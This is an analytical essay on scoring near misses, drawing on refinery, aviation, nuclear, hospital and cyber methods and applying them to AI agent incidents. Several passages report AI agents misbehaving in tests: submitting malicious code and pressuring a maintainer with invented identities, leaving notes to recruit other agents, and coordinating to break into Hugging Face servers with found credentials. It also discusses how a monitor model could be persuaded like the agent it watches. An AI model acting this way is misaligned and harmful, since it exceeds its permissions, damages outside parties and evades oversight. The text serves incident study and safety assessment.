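On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that made components for petrol. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Krause lists Texas City among several disasters that followed years of low or improving injury rates.

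Recordable injuries at a refinery are mostly things like falls and strains, which have little to do with how much liquid is in a tower. The events relevant to the explosion were in different records. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident, found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years and that most start-ups of the tower had involved high liquid levels. BP had not investigated these events.

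Like Columbia, Texas City is well known because it ended in disaster, so it can't establish that low injury rates *cause* complacency. But it does show why events should be sorted by the accident they could lead to. A fall from a ladder could have been fatal, while an overfilled tower that injured nobody could have caused an explosion.

A *precursor* is an event that completes part of a known path to an accident. The eight releases, unlike the twisted ankles, were precursors to an explosion. Nuclear regulators also calculate how likely a given precursor was to lead to reactor core damage.

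### Estimating crashes from near misses

Road-safety researchers have a method for estimating accident rates from near misses alone. It relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, extreme values.

Researchers film a junction and measure how close each pair of vehicles comes to colliding. A common measure is *post-encroachment time*, the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another arriving there. It puts harmless encounters and crashes on the same scale, where five seconds is routine, half a second is alarming, and zero is a crash.

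The researchers then keep only the close encounters, such as those with a gap under 1.5 seconds. Let y be how far below that threshold an encounter falls. A crash corresponds to y = 1.5. For a high enough threshold, a standard result says that the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how spread out the close encounters are, and ξ sets how quickly the tail falls off. The researchers estimate both from the filmed encounters and extend the curve to a gap of zero.

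If a junction has 100 close encounters a week and the best fit is σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.2, the chance that a close encounter is a crash is (1 − 0.75)^5, or about 1 in 1,000. That gives roughly five crashes a year. This estimate already accounts for exposure, because the camera records how often vehicles meet as well as how close they come.

The weakness is the extrapolation, because a few weeks of video may not be enough to distinguish a ξ of −0.2, the value used here, from −0.25 or −0.3. At −0.25, the same junction would have about one crash every 13 years. At −0.3, the formula would predict no crashes.

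In *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (2006), Songchitruksa and Tarko estimated right-angle crashes at junctions with traffic lights without using crash data, then compared the estimates with crash records. At seven of 12 sites, the estimate fell within the confidence interval from the records. That is a respectable start, but not accurate enough to rely on for a single junction. The estimates were also very uncertain because the observation periods were short.

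The method works as well as it does because a near miss and a crash at a junction come from the same process and differ by a measurable amount. It would not apply to a driver who deliberately rammed another car. AI incidents rarely have an equivalent scale. For example, nobody knows how to measure how close a refused pull request came to being accepted.

### The collision over the Potomac

Aircraft do have such a scale. On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

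The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigated, found that evidence of the danger had existed for years. In March 2025 it published counts for October 2021 to December 2024, when the airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. A commercial aircraft and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, or about one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

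The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, already knew about these encounters. "The data was there. The data was in their own systems," the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). Controllers at the airport had also repeatedly warned the FAA about the lack of separation between helicopters on the river route and aircraft approaching Runway 33.

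The final findings explain why the warnings had so little effect. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review its helicopter routes and the available data as part of the probable cause. It also lists the lack of effective data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reports that the Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data and was unaware of some of the risks around the airport.

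FAA employees told investigators that managers discouraged some reports because the reports made the facility "look bad", according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. Investigators also concluded that controllers had probably become desensitised to near misses.

The DCA midair collision fits the research on near misses that people find reassuring. Controllers at the airport often let helicopter pilots keep themselves clear of other aircraft by sight. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) points out that because this had repeatedly worked, controllers would find it harder to notice when it was failing. On the night of the accident, the helicopter's instructor pilot said twice that he could see the jet, and both times the controller let him keep his own distance.

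The 85 close approaches are much more informative when considered with the layout of the airspace. Alone, they don't show that a collision was likely, because a similar count at another airport might never lead to one. According to Homendy, the route left 75 feet between a helicopter and a landing aircraft "at best". Investigators think an instrument failure probably made the helicopter's crew believe they were 100 feet lower than they were, an error larger than that gap. Someone who had looked at both the map and the counts would have seen how a collision could happen and that aircraft regularly came close to one.

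The NTSB has recommended that the FAA create an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of them. Until there is a definition, one analyst could honestly report 85 events and another 15,214 from the same radar data. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB*, an article for the aviation site AVweb, that by September 2026 the board had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable.

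### The missing denominator in AI incident data

The Washington counts are easy to interpret partly because the number of flights is known. AI databases usually have nothing like it. The number of incidents that reach a database depends on three things:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported

If reports of AI incidents double, AI systems may have become twice as dangerous, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may be more interested in them. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that these explanations call for very different policies and that a raw count isn't enough to distinguish them.

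Self-driving cars are the main exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. In healthcare, Santoro describes three possible denominators: every output of an AI system, every decision a clinician makes in response to an output, or every patient encounter in which a system is active. In a hypothetical case, the same injury could be reported as 1 in 200,000 outputs, 1 in 5,000 decisions or 1 in 1,000 encounters. A supplier and a patient would probably choose different denominators.

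Two papers from 2026 borrow methods from public health, where officials routinely have to act on incomplete case counts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) first requires the analyst to specify who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as a harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the trends in harm and exposure separately. If harm doubles while use quadruples, harm per use has halved, and the trend is "mitigating". If harm doubles while use rises by only half, the trend is "escalating". It is "concentrating" when fewer people are exposed but harm per use rises, and "receding" when neither is getting worse.

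Mengesha and colleagues recommend not classifying a trend when experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. This is sensible, because missing data can easily be mistaken for evidence of safety.

Their example concerns chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, in conversations with US users. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But their software's estimate of the number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, while others described a single person. Adding up entries that cover such different numbers of people makes little sense, even before accounting for exposure.

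In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort each type of incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". They tested statistical models on self-driving cars, for which California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving car incidents over more than ten years, reported after an average delay of 170 days. They concluded that models based on data like these could not determine the risk by themselves, so they propose that expert panels use the models as evidence and make the final decision.

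Their deepfake case shows how rough a substitute for exposure can be. Nobody knows how many deepfakes exist, so they used the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular software projects, and gave older bookmarks less weight. This number might track interest in the tools, but each user can make anywhere from zero to thousands of videos.

Comparing trends helps only if the share of incidents that get reported stays fairly stable, and a scandal or a new reporting law can change that share suddenly. The word "mitigating" could also mislead, because total harm can still be growing quickly. Both frameworks mainly track harms that have already occurred. For near misses, the denominator has to be the number of opportunities for a particular sequence of events to begin, such as the number of runs in which an agent could submit code to outside projects.

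Even with a denominator, two rates may not be comparable, as with the AISI and Anthropic test runs.

### Which AI events have a known path to disaster?

The evidence from mines, refineries and airports suggests sorting AI events by how much of the path to a larger harm people have already seen. The table sorts some common kinds of event this way.

| Event | Larger harm | How well the path is known |
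|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car brakes too late and clips another car | Fatal crash | Well known, with crash records and miles driven |
| A bank stops a payment requested by a cloned voice | Large financial loss | Well known, because similar frauds have succeeded |
| An agent submits malicious code to a widely used project | Break-ins at many organisations | Known from human attackers, but with no reliable rate for agents |
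| A chatbot fails to discourage a user from self-harm | Death | Alleged in several lawsuits, with cause and frequency disputed |
| An agent leaves notes inviting other agents to cooperate | Loss of human control over a large group of agents | Early steps observed, later ones hypothetical |
| A chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a shop | None of a much larger kind | No known path |

The malicious pull request belongs fairly high on this list because people have completed each stage of the path. In 2020, attackers hid code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Someone later spent over two years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to share control. That person then added a back door, which reached some test versions of Linux in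 2024 before an engineer noticed that logins had slowed slightly. AISI's agents also used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. They got much less far, but an investigator can identify the remaining steps.

The invitations to other agents are harder to rate. Agents did find and reuse what earlier ones had left, so limited cooperation occurred. No one has seen such behaviour lead to a group of agents that people can't stop, so any estimate of that outcome's probability would rest on argument rather than observed frequencies. That is a reason to describe the uncertainty rather than enter a low probability.

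Some AI harms don't follow this pattern. If a recruitment system slightly disadvantages thousands of older applicants, the total harm can be serious even though no single case is a near miss for something worse. Investigators need to count the people affected, because a search for precursors would miss the problem.

"No known path" also describes what people know at the time. Someone who discovers the path later will have nothing to search if the database discarded such events, or recorded them without the system, its permissions and what stopped it.

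## How do other industries rate harm that did not happen?

Someone who knows how a small event could lead to a disaster still has to judge how close it came to doing so. Nuclear regulators, aviation authorities and hospitals have official methods for judging this, which differ mainly in how much the rater must already know about how accidents happen.

### Counting safety layers at nuclear plants

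In 1990 experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious an event was. Events with no safety significance get Level 0, Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. A single death from radiation puts an event at Level 4. Three Mile Island was a Level 5 accident and Chernobyl was a Level 7.

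The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains that the scale includes potential harm because most events at nuclear sites are failures of equipment or procedure that hurt nobody. If raters looked only at consequences, nearly all of these events would get Level 0, and the scale would be useless for telling them apart.

Raters therefore consider three things: the effect on people and the environment, the effect on radiological barriers inside the site, and the loss of *defence in depth*, meaning the successive safeguards between a fault and an accident. The final rating is the highest of the three. For a reactor that has been shut down, raters assess defence in depth as follows:

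1. They identify the worst accident that could happen if every safeguard failed.
2. They count the independent safety layers that were still in place.
3. They look up a basic rating for that combination.
4. They can add one level for a common cause behind several failures, inadequate procedures or a poor safety culture.

An event rated on defence in depth alone can reach Level 3 at most, and only if the worst possible accident would be Level 5 or higher. If the worst accident would be Level 3 or 4, the limit is Level 2. An event generally gets the highest level allowed if one more failure would have caused the accident.

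The manual's worked examples include five in which a shut-down reactor lost its normal cooling. None caused any harm, but their ratings range from 0 to 3.

| What happened | What remained | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A rise in pressure closed the cooling valves | Four layers of equipment, and plenty of time | 0 |
| Faulty sensors closed the valves a week after shutdown | Ten hours to act, and several ways to add water | 0 |
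| A power failure stopped cooling for about six hours, 16 months after shutdown | A very long time to act, because the fuel had cooled | 1 |
| A rise in pressure closed the valves while the steam generators were open for work | Two layers of equipment, and five hours to act | 2 |
| Faulty sensors closed the valves soon after shutdown | One layer, and about an hour to act | 3 |

In the Level 1 case, cooling was off for six hours and the water warmed by about 0.3°C an hour. Its basic rating was 0, and poor maintenance raised it to 1. In the Level 3 case, the operators confirmed that the alarm was false and reopened the valves before the temperature went outside its limits. The Level 3 case was rated higher, even though the disturbance was smaller, because the plant had almost no other safeguards.

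For the accident levels, raters use the amount of radioactive material released instead of the doses people received, because a good evacuation can keep doses low even after a very serious release.

The scheme's most debatable feature is that it rates near misses no higher than Level 3. If each level is ten times as severe as the last, a Level 3 event counts for a hundredth of a Level 5 accident such as Three Mile Island, and a ten-thousandth of a Level 7. That is about right for a near miss that had a 1% chance of becoming another Three Mile Island, but much too low for one that had a 50% chance.

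The limit keeps near misses from outranking deaths, and the IAEA seems to want that separation at lower levels too. It advises raters not to raise the rating of most Level 1 failures of dose control, because an avoided dose would then get the same rating as a received one.

Counting layers also takes judgement. In two of the examples above, raters counted the long time available for action as a highly reliable layer in its own right. The IAEA says INES is not suitable for comparing the safety of plants or countries, and it excludes malicious acts from the scale.

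### Calculating the chance of core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more demanding method that produces a probability instead of a level. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar stuck valve 18 months before that accident, but the lesson had not reached the people who needed it.

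The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the process. Contractors screen 100 to 200 event reports from plants each year and discard about 85% of them. Analysts examine the rest using a computer model of the plant involved. The model contains the known sequences of failures that lead to core damage, with a probability for each failure. The analysts change the model to match what failed, then calculate one of two numbers.

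If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the *conditional core damage probability*. This is the chance of core damage given that the event occurred and given the equipment that was out of action. If equipment was faulty but nothing had yet tested it, they calculate the increase in risk over the time the fault lasted:

ΔCDP = P(core damage | faulty equipment) − P(core damage | normal equipment)

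When both apply, they use the larger number. A result of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶) generally makes the event a precursor. A result of at least one in a thousand (10⁻³) makes it a *significant* precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. At some plants, the precursor threshold can be higher for events that start an accident sequence, which keeps routine reactor shutdowns off the list.

The best-known significant precursor also happened at Davis-Besse. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the plant began a refuelling outage on 16 February 2002 that included an inspection of the nozzles in the reactor vessel's head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Three nozzles were leaking through cracks, according to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005). One of them had begun to crack around its circumference, and another came loose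 during repairs.

Boric acid in the leaking water had eaten a large cavity into the lid. The plant owner's investigation, as summarised by the NRC, found that the corrosion had begun as early as 1996 and continued for about five years. The lid normally had 165 mm of carbon steel. At the cavity, only 6.35 mm of stainless steel lining was left, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The lining was there to resist corrosion. It held back the reactor's pressure by itself, though engineers had not designed it to do so.

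If the lining had torn, water would have escaped from the vessel. Emergency pumps would have replaced it, first from a tank and then, once the tank ran low, by recirculating spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building. The NRC's analysis also covered two other faults at the plant: debris could have clogged the sump, and the high-pressure pumps might not have worked while recirculating. The simplest version of the path to core damage is therefore:

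ΔCDP ≈ P(lining fails) × P(recirculation fails | lining fails)

The NRC put the probability for all the faults together at 6 × 10⁻³, or about one in 170. A hypothetical example shows why combining the faults mattered. If the lining had a 2% chance of failing over the period, and recirculation then had a 30% chance of failing, the combined probability would also be 0.006. With the same hole in the lid but a sound sump and sound pumps, the chance of recirculation failing might have been 1%. The combined probability would then have been 0.0002, well below the threshold for a significant precursor.

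The NRC's separate process for inspection findings normally assesses the operator's failings one at a time, so it can miss combinations like this. The precursor programme includes everything that was out of order at the same time, whoever was to blame.

The famous 2002 corrosion scored lower than a 1985 loss of feedwater at the same plant, which scored 10⁻². The Browns Ferry fire of 1975 scored far higher than either. The NRC later put the chance of core damage from a fire that disabled as much equipment at 39%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, a blog post by an advocacy group. None of the three events damaged a reactor core. INES could not have rated any of them above Level 3 on defence in depth, but the NRC's probabilities for them differ by a factor of more than 60.

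Significant precursors are rare. An older NRC annual report counted 138 precursors over a decade and gave the 2002 event as the last significant one. The NRC once judged its own performance partly by whether there was no more than one significant precursor a year, so it had a stake in the results it was calculating, although the programme is separate from the staff who license reactors.

The probabilities depend on the NRC's models, most of which still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts assess those separately, often without assigning a number. The analysts look back no more than a year for other faults that overlapped with the event, and they exclude reports about security.

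The method can be used to assess a danger only after someone has found it. Before 2002, the industry and its regulators had worried mainly that a crack would eject a nozzle, and the extent of the corrosion surprised them. The plant had run for years with a growing cavity that no one had modeled. The final analysis, completed in January 2005, was useful for learning but came much too late to guide the immediate response.

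### Scoring a near miss in the air

European aviation authorities rate occurrences with the European Risk Classification Scheme, which "shall address the safety risk of an occurrence and not its actual outcome" under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020). Raters combine the worst likely accident with the barriers that stood between the event and that accident. They don't need a computer model of each aircraft. The scheme has applied since January 2021.

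A letter shows how severe the accident could have been. A potential mid-air collision is rated X if more than 100 people could have died, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, and I for one. E covers some kinds of accident in which nobody would have died.

The second part of the score comes from eight barriers, listed in the order in which they would normally act:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
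| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| 4. Awareness of the situation, and action on it | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems, and action on them | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including "providence" | 1 |
| 8. Low energy, for some ground accidents and injuries only | 1 |

Raters identify the barrier that stopped the accident. They add its weight to the weights of any later barriers that remained, and ignore the earlier ones, which failed to stop it. A table converts the total into a digit: 0 gives 0, 1 or 2 gives 1, 3 or 4 gives 2, 5 or 6 gives 3, and so on up to 9. A low digit means that little was left to prevent the accident.

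Suppose a 70-seat regional jet and a helicopter are on course to collide away from any city. An alarm sounds in the jet, and its pilots climb out of the way. The worst likely accident is a mid-air collision with 20 to 100 deaths, so the letter is S. Barrier 5 prevented the collision and contributes 3 points. If the pilots could still have swerved at the last moment, barrier 6 adds 1 point. Barrier 7 adds another because the aircraft might have missed each other by luck. The total is then 5, which gives the digit 3 and a score of S3. The scheme colours this score yellow, for elevated risk, and gives it a value of 500.

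The same encounter could have ended safely in other ways:

| What prevented the collision | Total weight | Score | Numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller noticed early and turned the helicopter | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | S4, yellow | 50 |
| The pilots obeyed the alarm | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | S3, yellow | 500 |
| The pilots obeyed the alarm in thick cloud, where they could not have swerved in time | 3 + 1 = 4 | S2, red | 5,000 |
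| A pilot saw the other aircraft and swerved | 1 + 1 = 2 | S1, red | 50,000 |
| Nobody acted, and the aircraft happened to miss | 1 | S1, red | 50,000 |

None of the five versions ends in harm, but the highest value is 1,000 times the lowest. An actual collision would be rated S0, with a value of 500,000.

The table also has some weaknesses. A skilful last-second swerve gets the same score as luck, though investigators would learn different things from each. One assumption about visibility moves the score from yellow to red. Raters often have to make such assumptions, and the regulation has separate labels for barriers they know remained and barriers they assume remained.

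The Commission provides numerical values for adding up many events, but these are not measured probabilities. For example, the 85 closest encounters between aircraft and helicopters near Washington before the 2025 collision would total 4.25 million if luck alone had prevented a collision each time and each collision could have killed 20 to 100 people. That is the value of more than eight actual collisions, yet none of the 85 encounters ended in one. Either many of those flights had better protection than luck, or the scheme overstates the danger of an S1 event.

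The arithmetic also assumes that the barriers fail independently. The weights add up, while each lower digit multiplies the value by ten, so the method in effect multiplies the barriers' chances of failure together. That is correct only if one barrier's failure doesn't make another's more likely, but an alarm and a last-second swerve both depend on the same two pilots.

Other aviation bodies score events in different ways, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) sets out how to convert scores from two other risk tools into European scores.

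### The Veterans Affairs matrix

Hospitals have less standardised equipment than airlines, and far more ways for things to go wrong. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, gave its staff a simple grid. *Close call* is its term for a near miss. Staff choose a severity and a frequency, then read off a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 3 (highest), as the National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix* shows:

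| How often it is likely to happen | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: several times a year | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional: several times in 1 to 2 years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon: sometime in 2 to 5 years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote: sometime in 5 to 30 years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

*Catastrophic* includes death and major permanent loss of function. *Major* includes lesser permanent damage, *moderate* covers a longer stay or more care for up to three patients, and *minor* means that no patient needed either. If a patient was harmed, staff score the patient's actual condition. For a close call, they score the most likely "worst case" for the system. This wording is meant to rule out far-fetched disasters, but raters must still use a lot of judgment.

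The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, applies the matrix to a patient who fell and hit their head on a hard object. Past falls of this kind showed that the injury could have been fatal, so the potential severity is catastrophic. The evaluator judges the frequency to be between occasional and uncommon and chooses occasional, the higher rating, to be cautious, which gives a score of 3. The centre advises using the worse of the actual and potential severities, which goes further than the VA's instruction to score a real injury by its actual severity.

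The centre calls frequency the most subjective part of the score, but in this case it made no difference, because every catastrophic event gets a 3. The score depends mostly on severity. The lower three rows of the grid are identical, so frequency changes the score only when events happen several times a year, and then only for major and moderate events.

It is also unclear what the frequency refers to. The VA told staff to find out how often the event occurs at their hospital, whereas the Massachusetts example estimates how often the bad outcome would occur. These frequencies can differ widely, since patients may fall every week without one dying from a fall in ten years. Later research suggests that people use risk matrices less consistently than the simplicity of the matrices would imply.

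The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Root Cause Analysis* explains that the score could determine whether a hospital had to carry out a full investigation, and that a close call could lead to one too. A hospital could therefore investigate a potentially fatal error before it killed anyone. The VA introduced this system in 2000, according to *The Veterans Affairs root cause analysis system in action* (2002). The department's inspector general (VA OIG) notes that a new directive replaced the VA's patient-safety handbook in March 2023, so the current procedure may be different.

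New Zealand's health service no longer rates near misses by their potential harm. The Health Quality and Safety Commission's *Consequence Table* (2012) had staff rate them by their most likely potential outcome. Its *Severity Assessment Code rating and process tool* (2024) puts near misses in the lowest class, alongside harm that needs little or no treatment. A nurse who catches a fatal dose just in time would presumably have reported a severe near miss under the older table and a minor event under the newer tool.

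### Cyber incidents and downward counterfactuals

The US National Cyber Incident Scoring System combines actual and potential impact in one score. Each incident gets a number from 0 to 100, a weighted average over eight categories. Some categories cover what has happened, such as the effect on services and how far the attacker got. Another, potential impact, estimates what the country would suffer if the affected organisation lost its services completely. The official weights are not public, but US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets people try the method with made-up values.

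A weighted average can give a dangerous near miss a low score. Suppose potential impact had a weight of 20% and the other categories shared the remaining 80%. A foiled attack on a national power grid might score 100 for potential impact and 10 in every other category, for a total of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. INES avoids this by using the highest of its ratings, subject to its limit.

Potential impact here also depends more on the victim than on the attack. A clumsy phishing email and a skilled break-in at the same power company would get the same value in that category. This helps because officials can look up what a company supplies and to whom, even when they know little about the attacker.

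Knowing what stopped an attack helps in judging what it could have done. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) sorts near misses into four types but doesn't score them. The type depends on whether a person or a system prevented the harm, and whether they did so by acting or by not acting. For example, a clerk can prevent harm actively by reporting a suspicious email, or passively by never opening it.

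Van Steen and colleagues' examples include the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank. Attackers sent fraudulent payment instructions for nearly $1 billion. An employee at Deutsche Bank noticed that one of them spelled "foundation" as "fandation" and asked about it. The researchers credit this question with preventing further losses of $850 million to $870 million. The thieves got away with about $81 million.

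Psychologists call a thought about how things could have turned out worse a *downward counterfactual*. After a disaster, people more often ask how things could have gone better. Gordon Woo, a specialist in catastrophe risk, argues that analysts should deliberately consider how past events could have been worse. In his method, they start with the actual event, change one detail for the worse, work out what would have followed, and repeat.

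In the Bangladesh case, the first change is to correct the spelling. That alone might not have released the rest of the money, because staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had also held many of the payments. They did so because the address of a bank branch in Manila included the word "Jupiter", which matched a name on a sanctions list. The second change is to give that branch a different address. Neither change requires a more skilled attacker, but together they could have let most of the remaining money through, making the loss more than ten times as large.

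An analyst who stopped at the misspelling would have missed the second piece of luck. The method is good at finding such hidden dependencies, but it doesn't show how likely they were. It also has no natural end, because an analyst can always imagine another misfortune. A sensible rule is to write down the evidence for each change and stop when there is none.

### What each method requires

The methods make very different demands on the people who use them:

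| Method | What raters need | Result for a near miss | Role of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| INES | The worst possible accident and a count of remaining safety layers | Level 0 to 3 | Raters use the higher of actual and potential ratings |
| Accident Sequence Precursor | A model of accident paths with probabilities | A probability of core damage | None; the list excludes events with actual core damage |
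| European aviation scheme | The likely accident and a weighted list of barriers | A letter and a digit, such as S3 | None |
| VA matrix | Staff judgement of severity and frequency | 1 to 3 | Raters use it when a patient was harmed |
| US cyber scoring | Choices in eight weighted categories | 0 to 100 | Raters average it with potential impact |
| Downward counterfactuals | A detailed account of the event and people who know the system | Descriptions of worse outcomes | It is the starting point |

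Methods that require more data give results that look more precise. The NRC can say that one event was six times as dangerous as another, while a nurse using a grid can only put an event into one of three groups. But the NRC's precision depends on decades of records about pumps, valves and generators. A weighted list of barriers is a compromise. Experts make many of the judgements in advance when they set the weights, so the results still depend on their judgement, but this is harder to see.

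### Applying the methods to AI agents

In principle, all of these methods would have rated the malicious pull request of July 2026 as more serious than the damage it caused. How well could they have rated it?

Adapting the NRC's method would require estimating the chances that the maintainer approved the code, that it then reached a release unnoticed, and that it caused serious damage once installed. None of these has a reliable rate for AI agents. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The NRC's thresholds for ordinary and significant precursors are only a factor of 1,000 apart, so an error that large could move an event from one threshold to the other. An honest analyst would publish a wide range, or use the method only to find which step most needs attention.

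Rating the event by counting safety layers, as INES does, is easier. An investigator could do it within days, without estimating any probabilities. With the filters off, the network open and no alarm yet raised, the main remaining layer was the maintainer's review, along with any checks between the project and its users. If those checks were weak, the event would belong at or near the highest level the scheme allowed for a near miss.

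The difficulty is in deciding whether the layers were independent. Suppose that three safeguards around an agent each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. Nuclear analysts often allow for common causes with a *beta factor*, the share of each safeguard's failures that would also disable the others. With a failure rate p of 0.1 and a beta factor β of 0.2:

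P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.02 + 0.0005 ≈ 2%

That is about 20 times the figure for independent safeguards. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

This is a realistic worry for AI agents. In the July tests, AISI's choice of set-up removed two safeguards at once, the filters and the closed network. Developers may also use one AI model to monitor another. If both come from the same company and learned from similar data, an argument that persuades the agent might also persuade its monitor. Nobody has measured a beta factor for such pairs across real deployments. INES raters can add an extra level for a common cause, which is a crude adjustment but at least makes them look for one.

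The barriers on aviation's list act in sequence, and an aircraft usually meets each one once in an encounter. Cyber systems, as van Steen and colleagues point out, face intelligent adversaries who adapt. An agent can try the same barrier repeatedly or look for a way around it. If a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of malicious changes, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. Scoring each attempt separately would make the reviewer look much more effective than they are.

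The nuclear schemes avoid this problem by excluding malicious acts or security reports. The European aviation scheme covers security, including cyberattacks, but measures severity mainly in deaths. Malicious code that emptied thousands of bank accounts without killing anyone would get the scheme's lowest severity rating for an accident. A version for AI would need its own scale of harms as well as its own barriers.

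Raters could apply the VA's matrix to AI incidents immediately, because it requires only a person's judgement. But relying on judgement would also cause problems, because someone can describe a route from almost any failure of a capable agent to a catastrophe, and the matrix gives every catastrophic event a 3, however remote. Its highest frequency category is several times a year, while a company that runs millions of agents might see the same failure several times an hour. Raters would need a frequency scale that extends much higher and a rule for what counts as a credible worst case.

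For the pull request, the US cyber score would depend heavily on whom officials treated as the victim. A small open-source project may have a few volunteers and no revenue, so losing it entirely would hardly affect the country, but harm to the hospitals and banks that install its software could affect it much more. Officials would have to score the project by the organisations that rely on it, and the number of users would be only a rough guide to which organisations those are.

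Downward counterfactuals are the best fit for a poorly understood field, because analysts don't need to know the paths to harm beforehand. They could start with the refused pull request, suppose that a tired maintainer had approved it, and trace what would have followed by checking release and installation records and testing the code in isolation. Such an approval is plausible, since AISI described some of the margins as narrow.

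This method would be harder to apply to the notes that one agent left for others, because the chain of events would soon depend on abilities that the July runs did not demonstrate. But writing the chain down would show exactly where the evidence ends, which a single score would hide. It could also provide the paths and barriers that the more exact methods need before anyone can use them on agents.

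## How can an incident spread through many AI agents?

In late July 2026, AISI's agents left notes for one another, which led to little more than some reused accounts. Earlier that month, one agent's request for help had started a far larger exchange of notes among agents being tested at OpenAI, and about 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

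OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. It intended each agent to work alone, but they could all reach the same internal store of software packages, and some used it as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the events from about 1,300 agent transcripts and the messages themselves. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

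| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, late evening | An agent with an impossible task asks other agents for ideas |
| Three hours after that message | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| Six hours after it | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them |
| 11 July, early morning | An agent manages to read files on a Hugging Face server |
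| 11 July, afternoon | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The share of agents active on the board who were taking part in the attack jumped from about 20% before its first success on 11 July to more than 90% soon after.

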